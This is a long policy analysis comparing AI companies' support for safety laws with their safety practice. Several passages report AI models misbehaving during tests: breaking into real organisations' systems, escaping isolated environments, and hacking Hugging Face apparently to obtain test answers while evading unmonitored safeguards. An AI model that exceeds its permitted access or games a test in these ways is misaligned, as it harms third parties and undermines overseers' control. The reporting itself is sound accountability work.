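In its summer index, the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with solid tests of whether its models can do AI research by themselves or scheme against their developers. The institute also praised the company for publishing system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give their models. Its first recommendation was that Anthropic reverse its retreat on pausing.

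Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The refusal is better evidence of care than a letter of support, because a careless company would have been less willing to give up the revenue. But the institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic's military engagements, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. When asked about the company's possible role in one such strike, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. A limit on military use gives little protection if the company can't find out whether the military followed it.

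### Incidents during tests

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It had reviewed about 141,000 test runs after OpenAI reported a similar incident, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models were meant to work in a simulation, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the simulation connected to the internet.

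In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident and corrected its first account. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and that their reasoning had been biased towards believing the targets were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. It found no sign that the models had tried to hide their actions or pursued goals of their own.

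In the assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious, and that one of its newer monitoring methods would have missed the worst incident. In a simulated version of that incident, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation lasting at least eight weeks. METR gets wide access to records, and employees may share confidential information with its investigators.

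SB 53 probably didn't require Anthropic to report these incidents, because the law's definition of loss of control covers only cases that result in death or injury. Anthropic therefore seems to have gone beyond the requirements of the law it endorsed. But it had a strong reason to look for incidents and disclose them, because OpenAI had just disclosed one of its own and outsiders would have asked whether Anthropic had any.

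The incidents reflect worse on Anthropic's monitoring than on its disclosure. The fourth took place in January, but Anthropic's first search missed it, and the company found it only in August, while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. In a separate case, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that one of Anthropic's models had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

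An outsider would have been largely right to infer from Anthropic's support for transparency laws that it would disclose failures, but wrong to infer that its testing was secure.

### The leaked federal bill

In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress in confidence. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would also preempt some state AI laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

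California's SB 53 uses the same figures to define the catastrophic risks a company has to assess and report on, but the draft uses them to limit when the government may step in. The word "imminent" also makes the threshold much harder to meet. A model that could help someone build a weapon over two years might pose a foreseeable risk without posing an imminent one.

The draft does provide for outside evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, to assess developers and their models periodically. The evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

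Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the leading bill in Congress, and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. Hashim also argued that passing it could forestall stronger regulation later. Gold (2026), in Semafor's *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, also described the company as on the defensive.

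An Anthropic spokesperson said its draft bill reflected proposals the company had been making publicly since June. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said policymakers had asked what those ideas would look like as legislation and that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that nobody circulates an ideal bill, but argued that a company offering Congress a template also signals what compromise would be acceptable, and found these terms unacceptable.

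Mowshowitz's argument is more convincing. In June, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block models that fail testing, and the draft's requirement of an imminent risk looks like a higher bar. The draft is therefore some evidence that Anthropic would settle for less in private than it asks for in public. The preemption clause is less clearly a break with Anthropic's earlier position, because the company had always preferred a federal standard. Whether it is a break depends on which state laws the bill would override and whether the bill's own duties are as strict. Anthropic has since said that it will revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

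### The "not a safe AI company" statement

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's initial public offering, which raised more than $81 billion. Its signatories declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

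*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center also accused Anthropic of weakening its scaling policy and lobbying to weaken safety bills. The Center is right about the policy, but its claim that Anthropic weakened it "quietly" is unfair, because the company published its reasons on the day the new version took effect. The leaked draft and Anthropic's requests for amendments to SB 1047 give the lobbying charge some support, but the charge leaves out that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and SB 315 when most of its competitors did not.

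The signatures show how widely people distrust Anthropic, but not why. The signatories include safety researchers who think it is moving too fast, accelerationists who want AI built as quickly as possible, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who now runs another AI company. They would disagree about what Anthropic should do instead.

Another signatory, Max Tegmark, chairs the Future of Life Institute, whose index ranks Anthropic first. The two judgements are compatible, because the index grades companies against absolute standards and gave even Anthropic only a C+. The ranking is useful to a customer choosing between developers, but the low top grade should matter more to a legislator deciding whether developers need stricter rules.

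Two months earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned and made a similar accusation, saying the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety (Fortune (2026)). Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. It also pointed to its scaling policy. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* describes this policy as setting out when to slow development, but since February the policy has called for slowing only under the two conditions that depend on competitors.

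### xAI's positions and practices

Musk has warned about AI for years. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking developers to pause training the most powerful models for six months, and he founded xAI the same year. The table lists later events in chronological order.

| Date | Policy position | Safety practice |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Musk posts that California should "probably" pass SB 1047 | xAI has no published safety framework |
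| July 2025 | xAI signs only the safety chapter of the EU Code | xAI releases its Grok 4 model without a system card and publishes one the next month |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | xAI sues to block a California law on disclosing training data | Users get Grok to make sexualised images of real women and some children |
| First half of 2026 | None found on SB 315 | xAI doesn't answer the Future of Life Institute's survey |
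| September 2026 | xAI joins the White House Accord | No published outside audit found |

Signing the safety chapter of the EU Code is xAI's strongest show of support for safety rules, because the company itself signed and the chapter contains specific duties. xAI declined the other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, but this doesn't show carelessness about catastrophic risk. It said it supported AI safety but considered the Code's copyright provisions an overreach. However, xAI signed within weeks of releasing Grok 4 without the document that would have let outsiders check its tests.

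xAI has since published a fuller safety framework, but because nothing in it ties the danger thresholds to release decisions, the Future of Life Institute called them "effectively non-binding". A threshold of that kind can't do what SB 1047 was meant to ensure. xAI could find that a model had crossed the line and release it the same day without breaking its own rules. One reviewer also described "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, which included no data on whether its models could do AI research.

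The images led California's attorney general, the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission to open investigations in January 2026. xAI restricted the feature only after a public outcry. SB 1047 would not have covered this kind of harm, so Musk could have sincerely supported the bill while neglecting the risk of such images. The scandal is still evidence about how xAI releases products, because sexualised pictures of real people are among the most predictable misuses of an image tool.

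The Future of Life Institute's previous index gave xAI an F for current harms, using evidence collected up to 8 November 2025, weeks before the scandal. That grade was a better warning of the scandal than Musk's support for SB 1047, which would have suggested that xAI was careful about safety.

### xAI since it joined SpaceX

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East now calls it SpaceXAI. In the first index after the acquisition, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. Only 0.19 points had separated fourth place from eighth in the previous index, but xAI fell mostly because its own score dropped. With its old score of 1.17, it would have come fifth, overtaken only by Meta.

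The institute listed recent progress for all nine companies except xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The missing survey response can't explain the finding that the thresholds don't govern releases, because reviewers could read the framework themselves.

The timing doesn't prove that the acquisition caused the decline. SpaceX could improve xAI's safety practices, since a larger parent can more easily pay for a safety team. If SpaceX appoints the outside auditor that the White House Accord calls for and publishes the findings, outsiders will have much better evidence about xAI than Musk's warnings provide.

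### Why the two records differ

Musk's support for SB 1047 was mainly a post that committed xAI to nothing. The company did not register a position, and neither he nor xAI later gave comparable support to SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. xAI put more effort into fighting the training-data law in court than Musk's post required, although that law deals with data rather than catastrophic risk. Anthropic repeatedly supported safety laws in its own name between 2024 and 2026, gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for them, and opposed preemption when the White House and most of Anthropic's competitors wanted it.

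Anthropic therefore backed safety bills more persistently and at greater cost than xAI, but the companies' records already differed before either supported a bill. By August 2024, Anthropic had been publishing a safety framework for almost a year and xAI had none. Someone who compared only those facts would have ranked the companies correctly without knowing their positions on SB 1047. Anthropic's long campaign is better evidence than Musk's post, but it may add little to what was already clear from the company's practices.

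Anthropic's advocacy also matched some of its practices better than others. The laws it supported require disclosure and outside checks, and in 2026 it added regular risk reports, gave its oversight trust a say in outside reviews and opened its records to METR. None of those laws requires a developer to stop, and Anthropic dropped its own promise to stop. This pattern best fits the explanation that companies endorse what they already do. Concern about safety may also have played a part, since Anthropic corrected its account of the incidents and the correction made its models look worse.

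If Anthropic backed a law that forced it to do something expensive it doesn't already do, such as delaying a model until a regulator was satisfied, that would be evidence of real concern and against the existing-practice explanation. The revised federal bill is an early test. If it still lets the government act only on imminent risks and overrides Illinois's audits without replacing them with an equivalent, commercial interest will look like the better explanation. The narrower prediction that Anthropic will be open about its failures would also be less credible if the company stopped publishing risk reports or kept METR from reporting its findings.

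The record supports treating Musk's remarks as statements that committed xAI to nothing and reveal little about its safety practices. The main reason for doubt is that xAI discloses so little. If an independent auditor found thorough tests and working release controls that xAI had never published, the scorecards would have been wrong about the company, and Musk's support for SB 1047 would have been the better guide. xAI could also weaken the case against Musk's remarks by backing an audit law in its own name before the vote, and then holding back a model that crossed one of its thresholds.

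## What OpenAI, Google and Meta did while opposing safety bills

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. In summer 2026 the Future of Life Institute scored all three below Anthropic and above xAI, the bill's two supporters. OpenAI's record is the most useful for testing whether positions predict practice, because the company went from opposing state safety laws to asking for stricter ones and had its most serious known safety failure during that shift.

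### OpenAI's opposition in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI argued that SB 1047 would chill the AI economy, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI never registered a position on SB 53 the following year, so its stance on that bill is harder to establish. But Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* names OpenAI and Meta among the companies that lobbied against it, and Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that OpenAI did. These reports support reading OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom as opposition.

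Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, criticized the letter. OpenAI had asked California to exempt companies that followed certain federal or international rules. Brundage called this "very disingenuous", because OpenAI had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation. He suspected that its real aim was to "make the number of bills go down". Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* quotes both remarks, along with an OpenAI employee who was also worried about the company's message. Brundage's complaint was fair at the time, but OpenAI published a detailed federal blueprint ten months later.

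Legislators weakened SB 53 twice in the weeks after the letter, on 29 August and 5 September, after discussions that included the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics (San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*). One of the September changes made some types of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm, which is probably why OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face later fell outside the law. There is no good evidence that OpenAI asked for that change. Senator Wiener, the bill's author, said soon afterwards that he couldn't recall many of the details.

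OpenAI's safety practices in this period compared well with its competitors' and were better than its lobbying alone would have led someone to expect. It scored highest of 16 companies for keeping its promises to the White House, on evidence up to the end of 2024, and came second in the Future of Life Institute's index a year later.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the company's first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework, its main safety framework. At that level, the framework requires extra safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged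 that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and so had broken the new law.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said indirect tests and its own experts' judgement indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an older, less capable OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

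OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and replied that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

Even if OpenAI is right about what it meant, it could have clarified the rule before releasing the model. SB 53 allows such revisions if the developer publishes and justifies them, so this would have taken little effort. The episode is therefore a small but informative test of whether OpenAI follows its rules when they become inconvenient. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public finding on the allegation has followed.

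### A new position and a new framework in May 2026

OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315 in May 2026, its clearest break with its earlier opposition, because the bill would bind it to yearly outside audits. On 28 May it also published a Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document meant to satisfy SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics that includes Calvin, calls the new framework a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework and lists several differences:

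| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model that reaches a critical capability | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such promise |
| Outside evaluators | OpenAI works with them on tests | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Largely not covered |

If California can hold OpenAI only to the newer document, the promise to stop development is no longer legally enforceable. Anthropic similarly separated its legal commitments from its voluntary ones. OpenAI made outside input optional in California in the same month that it backed compulsory audits in Illinois. The timing is awkward, but the two positions aren't strictly inconsistent, because auditing whether a company follows its rules is different from having outsiders test a model.

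The newer framework is stricter in one respect, because it covers loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework leaves out. OpenAI promised to assess every new model for that risk, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation, and to assign the model one of three risk tiers for each. But the system cards for its next major releases, in June, July and September, contained no tiers, according to a second Midas Project analysis reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI again said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53.

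Outsiders can check this allegation more easily than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can see that the tiers are missing from the cards. OpenAI may have assigned tiers without publishing them, but if so, it could have answered the allegation by releasing them. The Midas Project now counts at least three violations in 2026. Some came after OpenAI endorsed SB 315, so the company didn't start paying closer attention to its own rules when it endorsed the bill.

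### The Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days and involved about 700 agents, programs that use AI models to carry out tasks with little supervision (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). OpenAI disclosed the hack on 21 July, although SB 53 didn't require it to.

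Not For Private Gain assembled a timeline, largely from OpenAI's own reports and staff presentations. Agents that should have been isolated from one another began exchanging messages on 12 May. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. The company's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, weren't running on these tests. OpenAI learned that its models were responsible for the attack only after Hugging Face had detected it.

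OpenAI therefore endorsed SB 315 in the same month that its containment began to fail, though nobody outside the company could have known about the failure at the time. Not For Private Gain campaigns for tighter oversight of OpenAI, so its conclusions deserve some caution. But its main point, that OpenAI had several chances to stop, rests on dates OpenAI itself disclosed.

The Future of Life Institute had just ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, using evidence up to 3 June. None of the institute's six indicators in that domain covers whether a company can contain a dangerous model while testing it. OpenAI may have had the broadest tests in the industry, but the failure occurred in those tests. Two of the institute's recommendations were more relevant. It urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before broad internal use began, and to align its policy positions with its stated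 safety commitments.

In a letter on 3 August, the attorneys general of 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop testing its models' ability to carry out advanced attacks until it could run the tests safely (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Stopping the tests would have reduced the risk of another escape, but OpenAI would also have learned less about what its models could do.

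OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the hack but restricted them to 18 days of activity, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company responded. Their report is therefore mostly about the agents' behavior rather than OpenAI's.

### California's lawsuit

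California sued OpenAI on 16 November under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs that they had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. The state wants a court to order changes and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million, but the state's emergency officials had said the hack didn't meet that law's threshold for reporting.

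According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents, about a third. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas mostly with blog posts and other public material. If so, the company was resisting scrutiny by one part of California's government after asking another part for a stricter safety law.

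An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major developer has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the hack (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the complaint's claims. OpenAI is right that other developers had similar incidents. The 80 incidents show that OpenAI's public record was incomplete, but without comparable figures from its competitors, they can't show that it was worse than them.

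### OpenAI slows its training

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released, and it then paused some of its work. Critical is the top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised to stop further development at that level until it had worked out suitable safeguards.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that for two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Meanwhile, it isolated its test environments more strictly and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests in which its most capable models use tools. If the system flags a likely serious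 breach and staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power of the work it covers.

OpenAI's decision to slow the release of Astra is much better evidence of care than a letter of support, because it delayed products and used up expensive computing power. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had slowed one of its own models over cyber risk, and contrasted it with Anthropic, which in February had dropped its promise to pause. Anyone judging the two companies by their support for safety laws would have expected the reverse. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, also testified in May that the committee had formally requested delays to two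 model releases, which is some evidence of earlier restraint.

OpenAI kept its promise to pause, but the pause was limited. Research and customer products continued, and OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. Not For Private Gain points out that the Preparedness Framework contained no safeguards for models at the critical level, because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level. OpenAI hadn't updated the framework since April 2025, so it was designing safeguards for Astra after it already had the model.

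### Asking California for a stricter law

On 21 August, three days after describing its new safeguards, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or under evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for possible serious incidents and strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law, according to The Next Web.

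OpenAI wanted to limit serious incidents to conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but apparently not agents taking over OpenAI's own systems, which also happened. Under this definition, outsiders still might not hear about a containment failure before it reaches another company, which is when they most need to know.

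California appears not to have acted on OpenAI's request, which came ten days before the legislature finished its session on 31 August. WilmerHale's summary of the session highlights two auditing laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, but neither makes the change OpenAI asked for. SB 53 requires the state to review the law every year, so OpenAI will have another chance to ask.

OpenAI made its request so late that it was unlikely to succeed, so the company faced little risk of having to comply. If OpenAI made the same proposal at the start of the 2027 session and lobbied for it, that would be a stronger signal.

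### Whether position or practice moved first

| Date | OpenAI's policy position | OpenAI's safety practice |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Opposes SB 1047 | Leads 16 companies on the White House commitments |
| August 2025 | Asks Newsom not to add separate state rules | Has a framework that promises a pause at critical capability |
| February 2026 | No change found | Disputed release of GPT-5.3-Codex |
| May 2026 | Endorses SB 315 | Publishes a less demanding compliance framework; agents begin to evade isolation |
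| July 2026 | No change found | Models under test hack Hugging Face |
| 7–18 August 2026 | No change found | Slows Astra, pauses some training and extends monitoring |
| 21 August 2026 | Asks California to extend SB 53 | Largest training run still on hold |
| September 2026 | Signs the White House Accord | Releases Astra without the promised risk tiers |

OpenAI switched to supporting SB 315 in May, about three months before it visibly tightened its testing, and the endorsement did not prevent the hack. In August, OpenAI extended its existing monitoring to more of its training and testing, then asked the state to require such monitoring of every large developer. The August sequence fits the explanation that companies endorse what they already do. The May endorsement fits less well because the yearly audits in SB 315 went beyond anything OpenAI had promised in its new framework.

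### Accident, reputation or advantage

One possible motive for the August request is that OpenAI learned from an accident. The hack showed that a model can do harm before release, which SB 53 largely overlooks, and OpenAI spent money on the same precautions it wanted the law to require. Calvin welcomed this part of the request because the idea is still new to many policymakers and it helps for them to hear it from OpenAI. But the accident can't fully explain OpenAI's change in position, because the company had endorsed SB 315 two months earlier.

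The timing is also consistent with OpenAI trying to repair its reputation. By 21 August, 15 attorneys general had written to the company, California's legislators had held a hearing on the hack, and Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such attacks. A Business Insider journalist quoted by The Next Web suggested, more cynically, that OpenAI advertises how good its models are at hacking and then takes credit for slowing them down. But OpenAI played down the link to the hack, telling reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

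*OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of OpenAI, made a similar charge when the company appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its nonprofit board in September, saying the timing looked like a public relations move. But OpenAI's agreement with California required it to add a director of this kind by late October anyway, and the company chose someone with a background in safety.

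Commercial advantage is also a plausible motive, because a company that has just paid for new monitoring would benefit if its competitors had to pay too. One Google DeepMind employee told Business Insider that only the leading companies were in a position to slow down, and doubted that xAI would ever do so voluntarily. The employee's comments are as much an argument for making the rule compulsory as evidence of a selfish motive.

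Each motive would lead to different behaviour later. If OpenAI had learned from the accident, it would keep the monitoring after public attention faded and accept a reporting rule that covered its own systems. If it were concerned mainly with its reputation, it would let the proposal drop. If it wanted an advantage over rivals, it would support the duties it already meets and resist the others. So far, the narrow definition of an incident, the missing risk tiers and the dispute over subpoenas are evidence against the first and most generous explanation, while the delay to Astra is evidence for it.

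Brundage and Calvin were both more sceptical of OpenAI's account of its past than of its new proposal. Brundage wrote in the Guardian that companies can't complain about an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails", and noted that some now asking for regulation had recently tried to overturn most state AI laws. Calvin found OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny", given its behaviour at the time. Both have a stake in the debate, since Calvin's organisation, Encode, campaigns for AI laws and Brundage leads an institute that promotes outside verification. Their criticism still matches the record, because OpenAI expressed support for SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it.

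### Google

Google opposed SB 1047 in its own name but has mostly left its trade associations to oppose later state bills. TechNet opposed SB 53 unless amended, and the Consumer Technology Association asked Governor Newsom to veto it, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Google didn't give its own reasons, so outsiders can't tell which objections it shared.

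Google DeepMind's leaders have warned about AI risk throughout, and the Future of Life Institute told both Google and OpenAI to bring their policy positions into line with such statements. Not all of Google's staff share its positions. The DeepMind employee who spoke to Business Insider was among 1,134 people in the industry who had asked the US government for a way to slow the AI race.

Google's best-known lapse in disclosure came in March 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card. It published a card about three weeks later. Google had called the first release experimental, which is a weak excuse because the public could already use the model. The lapse was hard to predict from Google's record, since the company had scored 86 percent for public reporting in the study of the White House commitments. Google's opposition to SB 1047 wasn't much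 of a predictor either, because xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card a few months later, even though Musk had supported the bill.

Google has since broadened its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and models used inside the company. The institute still could not tell which body at Google could stop a release without top executives' agreement. Google's safety score was 1.55 in 2024, 2.08 in December 2025 and 2.01 in summer 2026. The indicators changed somewhat between editions, so the early rise is only approximate. Still, Google's practices don't seem to have worsened while its associations fought state laws.

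In September 2026, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test, The Indian Express reported. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had already disclosed incidents in which their models entered outside systems.

### Meta

Meta has been the most consistent opponent of the three. It lobbied against SB 1047, and its trade associations opposed the later state bills. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU Code, which its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Yet Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's safety ranking in 2026, while xAI, which had signed the Code's safety chapter, fell from fourth to seventh.

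Meta improved, but by less than its change in rank suggests. It overtook xAI and Z.ai, which both fell below 0.9, so it would have come fourth even with its old score of 1.10. Outside the Information Sharing domain, its average letter grade rose only from 0.92 to 1.00, equivalent to one domain improving by a single step, such as from a D+ to a C-.

The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with a more detailed framework, including provisions on loss of control, and with paying outsiders who find flaws related to catastrophic risks.

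Meta reorganised its AI work in mid-2025 under a new chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. It still ranked sixth in the institute's winter index, which used evidence collected up to that November. New leaders may need more than a few months to change a company's safety practices, but nothing in the index directly supports this explanation.

Meta's grade for risk assessment is still only a D+. Its testing would probably have become especially strong if the main reason were that a more capable model gave the company more to test and protect.

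Legal duties are the best explanation for the fuller framework. SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026, and the EU's AI Act applies to Meta whether or not it signs the Code. The institute found that all five American developers published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. These companies had taken different policy positions but produced similar documents under the same legal pressure. Legal duties don't explain everything, though. SB 53 doesn't require companies to pay people who report flaws, and xAI's score fell even though it faced the same duties.

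If this explanation is right, Meta improved partly because of the kind of law its associations had opposed. Anyone who predicted Meta's written rules from that opposition would have been wrong, because Meta had to write them once the law passed.

### How well opposition matched conduct

Opposition to SB 1047 was a poor guide to overall safety practice. The three opponents' scores in summer 2026 ranged from 1.32 to 2.28, and OpenAI later slowed a model to its own disadvantage. Opposition was also a poor guide to accidents, because models escaped or misused their test environments at Anthropic as well as at all three opponents. xAI has disclosed no such incident, which may only mean that it hasn't looked for or reported one. The companies' military policies also changed in similar ways. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of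 their models and reversed course between 2024 and 2026.

Policy positions and safety practices match most closely on outside audits. Google and Meta belong to an association that opposed Illinois's audit law, and the institute told both companies to set up audits of their frameworks. It praised Anthropic, which supported the law, for already promising them. This suggests that a company's objection to a particular duty can be a sign that it isn't yet performing that duty, a narrower claim than that opponents are careless. But the evidence is thin, since the same association represents both Google and Meta and may have had other objections to the bill.

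OpenAI fits the pattern less well. It endorsed compulsory audits, but its own compliance framework left outside input optional. Under the White House Accord, all three companies have promised to use an independent auditor well before Illinois requires one in 2028, which allows an early check on them. If Google or Meta publishes a serious audit before then, its association's opposition will look more like an objection to state law than to being audited.

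## Evidence from chemicals, tobacco and climate policy

Five AI companies are too few to establish whether policy positions predict safety practices, but researchers have studied similar questions in industries with more companies or longer records. Chemical companies have made voluntary safety promises since the 1980s. Climate researchers have compared companies' lobbying and pledges with their emissions. Internal documents show why one tobacco company supported a law that would regulate it.

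Much of this research was possible because the harm has a unit, which AI safety lacks.

| Field | Measure of harm | Main source of figures | Companies available to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Pounds of toxic releases, adjusted for toxicity | Reports that plants must file with the US government | About 1,500 |
| Climate | Tons of greenhouse gas | Company reports, plus estimates for companies that don't report | More than 1,000 |
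| Tobacco | Deaths and disease | Public health research | A few large manufacturers |
| Advanced AI | No agreed unit | Mainly the companies' own documents | Five main American developers |

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion turned against the whole American chemical industry, and in 1989 its main trade association created Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to adopt. It contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. California's SB 53 similarly lets AI developers choose their own thresholds, but the state can fine a large developer that breaks its own rules.

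In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other companies. They used government data on 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996 and weighted chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, and classed a plant as dirty if it emitted more than predicted.

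The companies that belonged to the programme in 1990 tended to be dirtier than others of their size and type. They were also larger and better known, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. King and Lenox suggest that membership gave poor performers a "smoke screen" by making companies look alike to outsiders.

In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies. This second test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. It is safer to conclude that joining the programme did not noticeably speed up companies' progress than that it slowed them down.

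The programme would have looked much better if only members had been measured, because the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1989, while members' rose by about 2. The trade association, the American Chemistry Council, still publishes figures without such a comparison. Its *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reports that members have cut greenhouse gas emissions per unit of output by 14 percent since 2017.

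Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticised the earlier study's method in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*. Companies choose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways that also affected their pollution. Plants' output figures were also unreliable, because a plant whose output fell by 20 percent might report a ratio of 0.8, 8 or 80.

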